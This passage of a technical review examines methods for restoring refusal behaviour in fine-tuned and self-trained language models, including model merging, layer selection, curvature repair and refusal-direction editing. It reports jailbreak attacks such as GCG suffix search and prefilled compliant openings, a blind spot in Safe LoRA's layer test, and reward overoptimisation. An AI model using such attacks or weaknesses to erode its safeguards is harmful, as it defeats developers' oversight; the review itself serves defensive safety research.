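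RESTA did much worse in these experiments than in its own paper. After full fine-tuning of the small TinyLlama model on mathematics, adding a safety vector cut GSM8K accuracy from 15.1% to 2.9%, close to the 1.3% the model had scored before fine-tuning. A safety vector can evidently remove a newly learned skill as well as the damage to safety. SOMF kept accuracy at 15.2%.

### Choosing layers by the direction of their updates

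Safe LoRA needs no safety examples and no further training, only the pretrained and aligned versions of a model. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, adopt its test for deciding which parts of a fine-tuned model need repair. For each weight matrix W with a LoRA update ΔW, the test calculates

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

V is the change that alignment training made and ‖V‖ is its length. Multiplying an update by C keeps mainly the part that lies in the directions alignment changed most, so ρ is close to 1 when the update already lies in those directions. If ρ falls below a chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. SafeMERGE instead replaces it with an average:

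ΔW_merged = λΔW_trained + (1 − λ)ΔW_safe

ΔW_safe comes from a separate copy of the aligned model given extra safety training. The researchers trained copies on between 100 and 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers and kept the safest one. In their examples, λ = 0.7 to 0.8 and thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75 worked best. SafeMERGE then changed 28 of the 64 updated matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

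The test cannot distinguish an update that moves toward alignment from one that moves away from it. Suppose V is (1, 0). The updates (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have ρ = 0.6, although the first moves further in the direction of alignment and the second moves back. An update of (−1, 0), which exactly undoes the alignment training, has ρ = 1 and passes at any threshold. The same is true of full matrices, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, leaving ρ unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues describe the failing layers as those whose updates are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but only perpendicular updates lower ρ.

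The table compares the methods on three of the eight model-task combinations they tested. For each model, the first row shows task accuracy and the second shows the share of harmful answers to DirectHarm requests. "Whole merge" is their version of the merge that Farn and colleagues proposed.

| Model and task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Whole merge | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
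| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 64.5% | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Harmful answers | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Harmful answers | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 65.7% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Harmful answers | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

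RESTA kept only about a tenth of the skill gain in these three cases. The researchers could not obtain RESTA's original harmful dataset, so they made their unsafe copies from other data, which may have produced a more disruptive vector. Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the skill but restored less safety. SafeMERGE had the best balance of safety and skill. For Llama-2, it was exactly as safe as the whole merge and kept 98% of the skill gain, compared with 53% for the whole merge.

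Djuhera and colleagues say the whole merge lost skill because the aligned model erased what fine-tuning had taught. Across their eight combinations, the whole merge kept between 50% and 93% of the gain (G), whereas Farn and colleagues' merges kept all of it. The two results are not directly comparable, because Farn and colleagues chose the λ with the best task score, while Djuhera and colleagues always used 0.5. Some of Djuhera and colleagues' models had also gained much more from fine-tuning, so there was more to lose. Their formula also adds half of the aligned model's weights to the fine-tuned model's instead of averaging the two, and may not describe the same operation. Even so, G + R was above 1 in all eight cases, so the whole merge did better than a one-for-one trade.

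SafeMERGE's advantage over the whole merge comes partly from merging with a safer model. The whole merge used the aligned Llama-3.1 model, which answered 11.3% of the DirectHarm requests harmfully, while SafeMERGE used a safety-trained copy, which answered 6.3% harmfully. Varying the threshold gives better evidence for layer selection because the safe model stays the same. As SafeMERGE merged more layers, safety improved but the task score fell.

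The researchers also tried choosing layers by how far their weights had moved. This reduced Llama-3.1's GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%, below the 73.8% it scored before any fine-tuning. They take this as support for choosing layers by direction instead of distance. However, it is odd that averaging some layers of two working models did so much damage when averaging others did none. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a useful check.

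### Weak anchors

Djuhera and colleagues warn that not every "Instruct" model is safe enough to serve as an anchor, and give Mistral-7B-Instruct as an example of one that is not. In their results, the original Llama-2 chat model gave harmful answers to 5.0% of the DirectHarm requests, and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct to 18.2%. Even a perfect restoration of the Qwen model's original behaviour would therefore leave it giving harmful answers to nearly one in five of these requests.

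A developer could give the anchor more safety training before merging. With 500 examples, the Qwen model's rate fell from 18.2% to 6.8%, but with 2,500 it fell only to 9.2%. This would work equally well before a self-training loop begins, since the developer needs to prepare the anchor only once. The risk is that the anchor also learns to refuse harmless requests, and the merged model then refuses them too.

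### Using the curvature of the loss

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start from the fine-tuned model and move it in a direction that makes harmful answers less likely at little cost to the task:

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

L_harm is the model's loss on harmful examples, and following its gradient upwards makes those examples less probable. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on ordinary task examples, so multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement in directions where the task loss curves steeply. If two weights affect harmful answers equally but have task curvatures of 100 and 1, the first moves only a hundredth as far as the second.

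Computing H in full is impossible for a large model, so the researchers approximate its inverse from successive gradients and restrict the update to the LoRA weights. They also limit the size of the step, aiming to keep the task loss from rising by more than 0.1. The method needs harmful examples and task examples but no second model.

They fine-tuned three aligned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. Each cell lists results for the aligned, fine-tuned and restored models, in that order. The harmful answers are responses to 382 AdvBench requests. Lower task loss is better.

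| Model | Harmful answers | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 → 25.5 → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 → 24.7 → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 → 21.4 → 0.0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 |

The restored models kept roughly 86–92% of the improvement in task loss and recovered at least 93% of the lost refusals. Safe LoRA also restored Llama-2 completely, but with it Llama-3.1 still answered 11.0% of the requests harmfully.

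The repair was less complete against an attack that supplies the first four tokens of a compliant answer. This attack succeeded on 47.4% of requests to the aligned Llama-3.1 model, 78.4% to the fine-tuned model and 63.0% to the restored model, so the repair reversed about half of the increase (R = 0.50). Shallow safety alignment could explain why the repair was less complete here. A merged model could have the same weakness, and tests with direct requests would not reveal it.

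The researchers justify the method by arguing that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content largely intact. In six models, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations between 0.77 and 0.995, compared with −0.06 to 0.51 for general instructions. But a high correlation shows only that the examples kept their relative order. If fine-tuning had made every harmful example more probable by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 and the model would still be less safe.

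### Writing the starting model's refusals into the weights

SPECTRA changes a model's weights so that harmful prompts push its internal activations towards refusal. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, begin by finding a refusal direction in the starting model. They compute the difference between its average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. They compute this difference at many layers and token positions, then choose the direction that best suppresses refusals when removed and causes them when added.

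With r for this direction, they change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π is a projection that keeps the output directions most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. If the matrix previously produced an output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The added push is large when h resembles the model's response to harmful prompts and should be small otherwise. Finding r takes 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, and finding Π takes a further set of harmful ones. The method uses no gradient training. In practice, Π kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions for two of the three Llama-2 models, so it is not very selective.

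The researchers repaired publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. GCG is an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The researchers ran it on both the original and the repaired models, so the jailbreak test is fair. The last column shows results for harmful requests from each model's field.

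| Model | Direct requests | GCG | Requests from its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0 → 0% | 31 → 6% | 28.8 → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0% | 66 → 43% | 17.0 → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0% | 62 → 47% | 8.45 → 7.05% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1 → 0% | 36 → 0% | 20.0 → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0% | 66 → 1% | 71.8 → 7.0% |

Medical accuracy did not change in either medical model. On FinanceBench, Llama-2's score rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and Gemma-2's fell from 68.0% to 66.7%. The Gemma-2 finance model had the largest loss on a general test, five points on yes-or-no reading questions.

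These results show that SPECTRA made models safer, but not how much of their earlier safety it restored, because the table has no scores for the starting models. The Llama-2 models had no measurable problem with direct requests to begin with. The researchers also tuned the strength and the projection separately for each model, so a developer who used fixed settings might see smaller gains.

Chhabra and colleagues also compared false refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions. SPECTRA, their own method, raised the false refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and SafeMERGE raised it by 15.0. Djuhera and colleagues had found almost no change on IFEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but neither measures refusals of harmless requests. Part of SafeMERGE's safety gain may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds. An independent test would be valuable because Chhabra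 and colleagues were comparing their own method with others.

One experiment supports keeping a copy of the starting model. Chhabra and colleagues tested two refusal directions by writing each into the same layer of the medical Llama-2 model, using a simpler version of the method without Π. The GCG attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4% with the starting model's direction, but only to 25% with the fine-tuned model's. A fixed anchor seems preferable here for the same reason as in a repeated merge.

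They also found that the chosen layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction after fine-tuning. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. SPECTRA therefore compensates for damage in earlier layers without repairing it, and a method that looked for damaged weights in the chosen layer would have found little to repair.

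### Does safety have directions of its own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind many of these methods on five Llama and Qwen models. They split the weight change from alignment training into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top directions span a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane. They repeated the analysis on the weight change from safety training alone. If either subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should affect it differently from harmless training.

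In the first experiment, they fine-tuned aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. The two updates had about the same share of their squared length there, no more than in a random subspace of the same size. But the kept part of the mathematics update improved mathematics more than a random part did, and the kept part of the harmful update made the model more harmful than a random part did. Any change along the top alignment directions therefore seems to have a large effect.

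The second experiment used a single dataset that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The researchers tried to filter out the harm by removing the alignment directions from the update. Skill and harmfulness fell together, and skill fell faster than when they removed random directions. When they instead kept only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions, G + R was about 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 in the Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using an AI judge's harmfulness ratings in place of ASR. In the two larger models, this was worse than a one-for-one trade, and random directions did slightly better.

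In the third experiment, the researchers measured the overlap between the main subspaces of different updates, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Harmful updates overlapped more with mathematics updates than with the alignment change. In the fourth, they compared activations from different prompts. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts. They also repeated the weight experiments on individual layers and found no layer that cleanly separated safety from learning.

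This casts doubt on the test in Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, because V is the same alignment change that Ponkshe and colleagues found to be unspecific. A low ρ means that an update lies outside the directions alignment changed most, but such an update may be harmless. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any defence based on filtering subspaces will remove skill along with harm.

The selective methods can work even without a separate safety subspace, as long as they find places where restoring safety loses less skill than it does elsewhere. Suppose restoring one layer would recover 30% of the lost safety while losing 10% of the skill gain, and restoring another would recover 10% of the safety while losing 30% of the skill gain. A developer should restore the first layer, even though both layers affect both safety and skill.

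Most of the successful methods also add information about safety, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues only removed parts of an existing update. RESTA and the curvature method use harmful examples, SOMF uses preference pairs, SafeMERGE uses a safety-trained model, and SPECTRA uses activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Safe LoRA adds no such information and is the closest to Ponkshe and colleagues' filters. It usually restored the least safety in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, as we would expect if the critique is right.

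A useful refusal direction can also exist when the subspaces for harmful and harmless prompts overlap. For example, if every harmless prompt produced an activation of +1 along some axis and every harmful prompt produced −1, both sets would lie on the same line. Their overlap would be 1, the maximum, but a threshold at 0 would separate them completely. The fourth experiment is therefore consistent with SPECTRA, which uses the difference between the two averages. The experiment shows that harmful and harmless prompts use much of the same internal space, but a model could still tell them apart.

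In self-training, the critique applies most strongly to filtering the task vector. Self-training data usually has no distinct harmful portion, so the skill and the damage may be even harder to separate than in the mixed dataset. Methods that add safety information look more promising, because a developer can prepare a refusal direction or a safety-trained copy before the loop starts and reuse it after every round. It is unknown whether a vector built from harmful question-and-answer pairs would match the damage from self-training.

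### Constraining the training instead

A developer can also try to prevent the damage during training. AsFT, the method behind the "narrow safety basin", penalizes updates based on their orientation relative to the alignment direction. Ponkshe and colleagues' results cast doubt on that direction as a guide to safety too. SaLoRA constrains activations instead, using a fixed module that keeps what the model learns perpendicular to its existing safety features. In Bach and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 gave 8.1% harmful answers with SaLoRA, compared with 3.0% with the curvature repair, but SaLoRA's task loss was slightly lower, at 1.2 compared with 1.3.

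WSR-Tune uses activations to decide which weights to constrain. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety is spread over too many individual weights to protect by freezing some of them. They first rewrite each weight matrix in new coordinates:

W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the main directions of the layer's input activations when the model processes harmful prompts with safe refusals. In these coordinates, safety should depend on fewer parameters. The researchers use gradients on the same safety examples to find those that matter most for safety, freeze them, and train the rest on the new task.

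They tested this on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, averaging attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average was 53.84% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.95% when they froze the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights, and 18.43% when they froze 50%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.67%. This fits the view that safety is entangled with other abilities in the original weights, but suggests better coordinates can partly separate them.

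The main advantage of a constraint is that training can still find another way to learn the task. A repair changes the weights after training, when some of the skill may already depend on them. However, a constraint requires the developer to control training from the start, while a merge or a repair can fix a finished checkpoint. Prevention is also not always more effective. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, mixing 2,500 safety examples into Llama-3.1's mathematics training gave 77.4% accuracy and 12.5% harmful answers, and SafeMERGE did better on both.

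In a self-training loop, a constraint also helps by acting while the model is still producing its own training data. If safety were repaired only at the end, increasingly unsafe models would write the answers for every later round. But constraints chosen at the start may become outdated. WSR-Tune fixes its coordinates and frozen values before training, using the starting model's activations. If many rounds of self-training change the earlier layers, the frozen parts of later layers will receive different inputs. The weakened refusal signal in the medical Llama-2 model shows that different inputs can reduce safety even when a layer's own weights have hardly changed.

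## Merging inside the self-improvement loop

Merging after every round, instead of once at the end, also changes the training data, because a model closer to the aligned one writes the next batch of answers. Yuan and colleagues built such a loop and found that it preserved reasoning skills that self-training would otherwise have damaged. Other loops merge with a more recent model, penalise drift during training, or go back to the original weights each round. The results from these loops concern reasoning, programming and reward scores, so they allow only indirect conclusions about refusals.

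### Iterative Model Merging

Yuan and colleagues wanted to fix a side effect of self-training on mathematics. Accuracy rose on questions like those in the training set but fell on other reasoning tests. They call the resulting models "superficial self-improved reasoners". Their remedy, Iterative Model Merging, repeats four steps:

1. The current model goes through a round of self-training, with three passes through its own correct solutions.
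2. The researchers use DARE to thin out the resulting weight changes at random.
3. They average the result with the original model in equal shares (λ = 0.5).
4. The merged model starts the next round.

With θ₀ for the original model, θₜ for the merged model at the start of a round and δₜ for that round's change after DARE, the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) θ₀ + λ (θₜ + δₜ)

The anchor, θ₀, never changes. DARE probably matters little here, since there is only one trained model to merge, but the researchers did not run the loop without it.

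The experiments ran for three rounds on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama2-7B, with either GSM8K or MATH as training data. They compared merging with plain self-training, mixing in data from earlier rounds, and accumulating all the data so far. Accuracy on the training subjects began to fall in the first or second round with each alternative. It did not collapse with merging, and the merged models scored best.

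The effect on other tests was mixed. The table shows accuracy in the third round. SVAMP and ASDiv contain arithmetic word problems, MathQA is a multiple-choice mathematics test, and MMLU-STEM covers science and mathematics.

| Model and test | Original | Trained | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MathQA | 62.5% | 12.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 53.6% | 41.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, SVAMP | 77.7% | 60.2% | 64.7% |
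| Qwen 1.5B, ASDiv | 82.8% | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B, SVAMP | 39.6% | 33.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama2-7B, ASDiv | 51.9% | 41.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B, SVAMP | 7.3% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B, ASDiv | 8.7% | 46.7% | 17.6% |

Merging recovered at least four-fifths of the loss for Llama and on two of the four tests for the larger Qwen model. On the other two, SVAMP and ASDiv, it recovered only about a quarter of the larger Qwen model's loss. The smallest model had improved a lot on the word problems, but merging removed most of that gain, leaving a G of 0.08 on SVAMP and 0.23 on ASDiv. Yuan and colleagues mention a similar exception on MAWPS, another set of word problems, where training had raised the smallest model's accuracy from 12.8% to 62.9%. They suggest that MAWPS closely resembles the training questions.

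Some of these swings may reflect answer format more than reasoning. MathQA offers five choices, so random guessing would score about 20%, and a model at 12.8% is probably not answering in the expected format. The smallest model's original scores are also odd, since it got 37.9% on MathQA but only 7.3% on SVAMP, whose problems are simpler. If training taught it to format its answers properly, averaging may have restored its earlier format. A tendency to restore earlier behavior would help preserve refusals, but it would also undo useful changes from training.

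### The odd entry in the distillation table

Yuan and colleagues also tried one merge after training on solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Although this is distillation rather than self-improvement, it gives the paper's clearest comparison of a merged model with the two models it combines.

| Student and test | Original | Distilled | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 63.0% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
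| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 24.3% | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAT-Math | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MAWPS | 90.0% | 72.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 3.6% | 49.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama2-7B, MATH | 3.6% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama2-7B, SAT-Math | 25.0% | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama2-7B, MAWPS | 64.1% | 55.1% | 76.6% |

The merged Qwen model scored 24.5% on MAWPS, 48 points below the worse of the two models it came from. The paper does not explain this. A misprint or a scoring failure is more likely than a real loss of arithmetic skill, because the same model solved 71.6% of the GSM8K problems, which are generally harder. But if the figure is right, a halfway merge can lose a skill that both of the merged models have, even when the anchor is the starting model.

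Other merges in the self-training loop also scored lower than both of the models they combined, though by smaller margins. In the second round, the larger Qwen model scored 59.6% on ASDiv after merging, compared with 64.8% before merging and 82.8% originally. The smallest model's first two merges scored lower than both of the models they combined on SVAMP and ASDiv.

The SAT-Math improvements are weaker evidence than they look. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests the test had only 32 questions. If so, Qwen's gain of 12.5 points is four more correct answers, and Llama's gain over its original score is one.

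According to an appendix, some models cannot improve themselves this way. If training lowers a model's score, merging may not raise it above the original model's score. The researchers saw this mostly in models that were already good at reasoning. The appendices report no safety scores, and the additional tests all measure mathematics or science.

### The layer analysis

To explain why self-training damaged general reasoning, Yuan and colleagues estimated how important each layer is. Their score for a layer is

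I = Σ |(∂L ÷ ∂W) × W|

summed over the layer's weights W, where L is the loss on a dataset. Each term estimates how much the loss would change if they set that weight to zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, the early and late layers mattered most for MATH problems, while the middle layers mattered most for ordinary book text.

They then measured how much training had changed each layer's weights. Self-training changed the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B most, while Qwen's own mathematics training, which used 700 billion tokens, had mainly changed the early and late layers. They concluded that self-training partly memorises its data in layers that contribute little to reasoning.

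The comparison doesn't establish that self-generated data caused the middle layers to change most. Training on 7,500 real MATH examples also changed those layers most, although it changed the early and late layers more than self-generated data did. The two training runs the researchers contrast also differ greatly in length, and training may change the middle layers first, so a short run would mostly affect those layers.

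The analysis also doesn't explain why merging works. Averaging with a single λ of 0.5 halves the change in every layer, so the middle layers remain the most changed, by the same proportion relative to the others. Any benefit within a round must come from making all the changes smaller. The researchers list merging with a different λ for each layer as future work, which could address the mismatch directly.

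### How far a merged loop can move

A simple model shows what repeated merging does to distance. Suppose every round of training moves the weights by the same displacement u, and write d(t) for the model's displacement from the original after t rounds. Without merging, d(t) = tu. With a fixed anchor, each merge shrinks the whole displacement so far, including what remains from earlier rounds:

d(t + 1) = λ(d(t) + u)

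Starting from d(0) = 0, this gives

d(t) = λu(1 − λᵗ) ÷ (1 − λ)

which levels off at λu ÷ (1 − λ). With a moving anchor, the merge shrinks only the latest round's change, so d(t + 1) = d(t) + λu and d(t) = tλu. The table gives the distances as multiples of u.

| Loop | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | none |
| Moving anchor, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | none |
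| Fixed anchor, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fixed anchor, λ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.44 | 5.86 | 7.91 | 9 |

With a fixed anchor and λ = 0.5, the merged model never gets further from the original than one ordinary round of training would take it. Three rounds cover seven-eighths of that distance, so Yuan and colleagues' loop may already have been close to its limit. In this mathematical model, a moving anchor only slows the drift, as smaller training steps would, and twice as many rounds at λ = 0.5 would cover the same distance as training without merging.

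The limit applies to skill as well as damage. After three rounds at λ = 0.5, the first round's change has a weight of only 0.125 and the latest has 0.5, so anything that later rounds do not practise fades. Training usually slows down as it approaches its goal, which makes the assumption of equal steps unrealistic, but a more realistic version has a similar limit. Suppose the best weights for the task lie at a distance D and each round covers a fraction r of the remaining distance. The merged model then settles at

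λrD ÷ (1 − λ + λr)

If a developer merges the model with the original after every round, its distance from the original never exceeds λD, where λ is the weight on the trained model and D is the distance that training without merging would reach. The developer could reach λD by training to the end and merging once. If each round covers half of the remaining distance to D, merging every round at λ = 0.5 stops the model a third of the way to D. The extra merges might still be worthwhile if they keep the training data cleaner.

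If successive rounds instead moved the weights in unrelated directions, distance would grow more slowly. Without merging, it would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With a fixed anchor, it would level off at about 0.58 times the distance moved in one round for λ = 0.5 and 2.1 times for λ = 0.9. A steady loss of refusals over many rounds suggests that at least part of the movement is in a consistent direction.

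A limit on distance protects refusals only if it is short enough. Under the quadratic argument, the eventual safety cost with a fixed anchor would equal that of one unmerged round at λ = 0.5, but 81 times as much at λ = 0.9. Thresholds could make the choice of λ even more delicate. Take the made-up example of progressive misalignment, in which a compliant opening starts at 1% and each round multiplies its odds by 1.65. If the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the weights, a fixed anchor would hold the probability of compliance at these levels:

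| λ | Eventual probability of compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 99% |

With a moving anchor and λ = 0.5, the probability would still reach 95%, but after 30 rounds instead of 15. A moving anchor would therefore look safe in an experiment too short to show this rise.

### Loops with a moving anchor

*Pangu Embedded*, Huawei's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, shows why developers might choose a moving anchor anyway. In each round, the current model attempts a pool of problems, and those of medium difficulty for it are the most likely to enter the training set. A teacher model has already written the solutions, so the method is distillation with a curriculum that adjusts to the model's ability. The developers fine-tune the model, average several checkpoints from the end of training, and add a fraction λ of the average change to the previous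 merged model, which serves as the anchor.

With merging, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.42% in the first round to 53.75% in the second and 57.25% in the third. Without merging, the final model scored 54.58%. Merging also raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 40.44% to 44.48% and on GPQA Diamond from 52.53% to 53.53%. These improvements are small. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.67-point gain from merging is less than one problem per attempt. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from averaging neighbouring checkpoints and how much from moving only part of the way from the previous model.

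The first anchor in this loop is a pretrained model, so it has no safety training for the merge to preserve. Hu and colleagues found that merging towards pretrained models lowered safety scores. A developer who copied the method for self-improvement would need to start from an aligned model, and even then the anchor would move further from that model after every round.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combine both kinds of anchor in a loop for RLHF. In each round, they start several training runs from the same model and merge the results with SLERP. They then interpolate between the merged model and the model that started the round, and start the next round from the result. After the last round, they interpolate between the final merged model and the original one. The moving anchor lets the model keep improving, and the last step produces a range of models at different distances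 from the original.

In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the procedure gave higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so we cannot tell from this result what happened to refusals. The method also takes a lot of compute because every round needs several training runs. A self-improvement loop could use only the final merge with the original model, which takes almost no compute.

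Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) directly compare ways to start each round in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model, with 410 million parameters, to score highly on an even smaller reward model. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, supplied new preference data each round, and its "gold" score showed whether the answers had really improved. Overoptimisation occurs when the small reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The gold score is like a safety test in self-improvement, because training does not optimise it directly and may lower it.

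They ran four rounds and tried three starting points for each round:

- The last model, with no merging. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.
- An interpolation between the last model and the one that had started the previous round, which is a moving anchor. It improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting. In runs that had overoptimised badly, it could not undo the damage.
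- The original model. This was the most robust choice, although the researchers note that it limits how much the model can gain from continued training.

So a moving anchor was better than none, but it carried the effects of bad early rounds forward. Restarting still benefited from earlier rounds, because the reward model could learn from the preferences collected in them. Interpolation improved when the researchers used a larger reward model, and they suggest that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds. The models were very small by current standards, and the gold score measured general preference, not refusals.

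### Penalties for drifting during training

Many reinforcement learning methods already limit drift with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's outputs differ from those of a reference model. The reference can be fixed or moving. WARP's reference is a running average of the model's own weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current model at every training step. If the model moved at a constant speed, this reference would follow about 100 steps behind it. The penalty would then limit how fast the model drifts but not how far.

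A moving reference may also tie a model to its own failures. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, rewarding code that passed its tests. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. The training problems had not changed, so Lin attributes the fall to excessive optimisation rather than a switch to new tasks.

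Lin then ran three stretches of 50 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. The table shows the success rate at the start, peak and end of each stretch.

| Method | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25 → 100 → 6% | 63 → 96 → 75% | 69 → 100 → 22% |
| Constant KL penalty | 25 → 100 → 7% | 56 → 100 → 10% | 75 → 94 → 8% |
| Increasing KL penalty | 31 → 100 → 0% | 63 → 100 → 6% | 63 → 100 → 0% |

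The runs with a penalty ended the second and third stretches in a worse state than the run without one. According to Lin, this happened because the penalty tied the model to the degraded checkpoint from the end of each stretch and kept it from recovering.

The figures only partly support this. With the constant penalty, the model ended the second stretch at 10% but started the third at 75%, though both figures should describe the same model. Either the measurements are very noisy or the checkpoint was less damaged than it seemed. The penalty also failed in the first stretch, when the reference was presumably still the original model, so a good reference was not enough to prevent the collapse, at least at that strength.

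A KL penalty and a merge can affect refusals differently. Developers usually calculate the penalty on the model's answers to training prompts, so one calculated on programming problems does not directly restrain answers to harmful requests. A merge shrinks the change in every weight, including changes whose effects do not appear in answers to the training prompts.

Lin also tested how much the starting checkpoint matters. Training for 20 more steps from the peak of the long run ended at a success rate of 81%, while training for 20 steps from a checkpoint 100 steps later ended at 0%. The average success rates over those 20 steps were much closer, at 27% and 24%, so much of the difference in the final rates may come from when each run stopped.

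Longer experiments give better evidence for stopping early. After ten stretches of 20 steps, the 7B model averaged 11.8% without intervention and 22.2% when Lin carried the best checkpoint forward and shortened the next stretch. But the confidence intervals overlap. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, reached 20.7% without early stopping, but the sharp falls within a stretch still averaged about 17 points. In a loop this unstable, a developer would have to decide which checkpoint to merge before choosing λ, because a collapsed checkpoint has no skill gain to keep.

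### Restarting from the original model

A loop can keep its gains in the training data and throw away the trained weights. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) used this approach with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One copy rewrote Haskell programs to behave either identically or subtly differently, and the other had to tell which. A pair of programs could enter the training set only after software had checked a proof of equivalence or an example of the difference.

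The researchers trained the rewriting model for seven rounds. The version trained in each round wrote the examples for the next. To avoid accumulating bias, they started every round from the original model and fine-tuned it on the new examples and those retained from all earlier rounds.

The model's success rate on Haskell versions of two programming tests still rose, from 17.7% to 26.3% on one and from 26.7% to 34.3% on the other. The puzzles also became harder, with average difficulty for an untrained opponent rising from 0.50 to 1.18 on a scale of 10. However, the experiments varied the mix of puzzles and not the starting point, so they can't show whether restarting helped.

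Restarting prevents displacements from adding up, since every model is a single training run away from the original. It takes more compute than merging because the training set grows each round. Drift can also still return through the data. If the latest model has started to comply with borderline requests, its answers can teach the restarted model to do the same. In the self-distillation runs, the damage depended on a teacher that changed along with the student, and a loop with restarts still has such a teacher. Filtering for correct programs would not remove this influence.

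The useful skill a model learns in the puzzle game can also be a risk in itself. The researchers acknowledge that learning to make hard-to-detect changes to programs may teach a model to hide backdoors. A test with direct harmful requests would not measure that ability.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a newer case of restarting. A 27-billion-parameter model diagnoses its own mistakes and edits its weights without gradient training. Each editing session starts from the original weights, and any edit the model submits replaces the version in use, so edits from different sessions do not accumulate. In one version of the procedure, the model checks its edit on practice problems before submitting it, and a developer could add a refusal test at the same point.

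### The missing safety test

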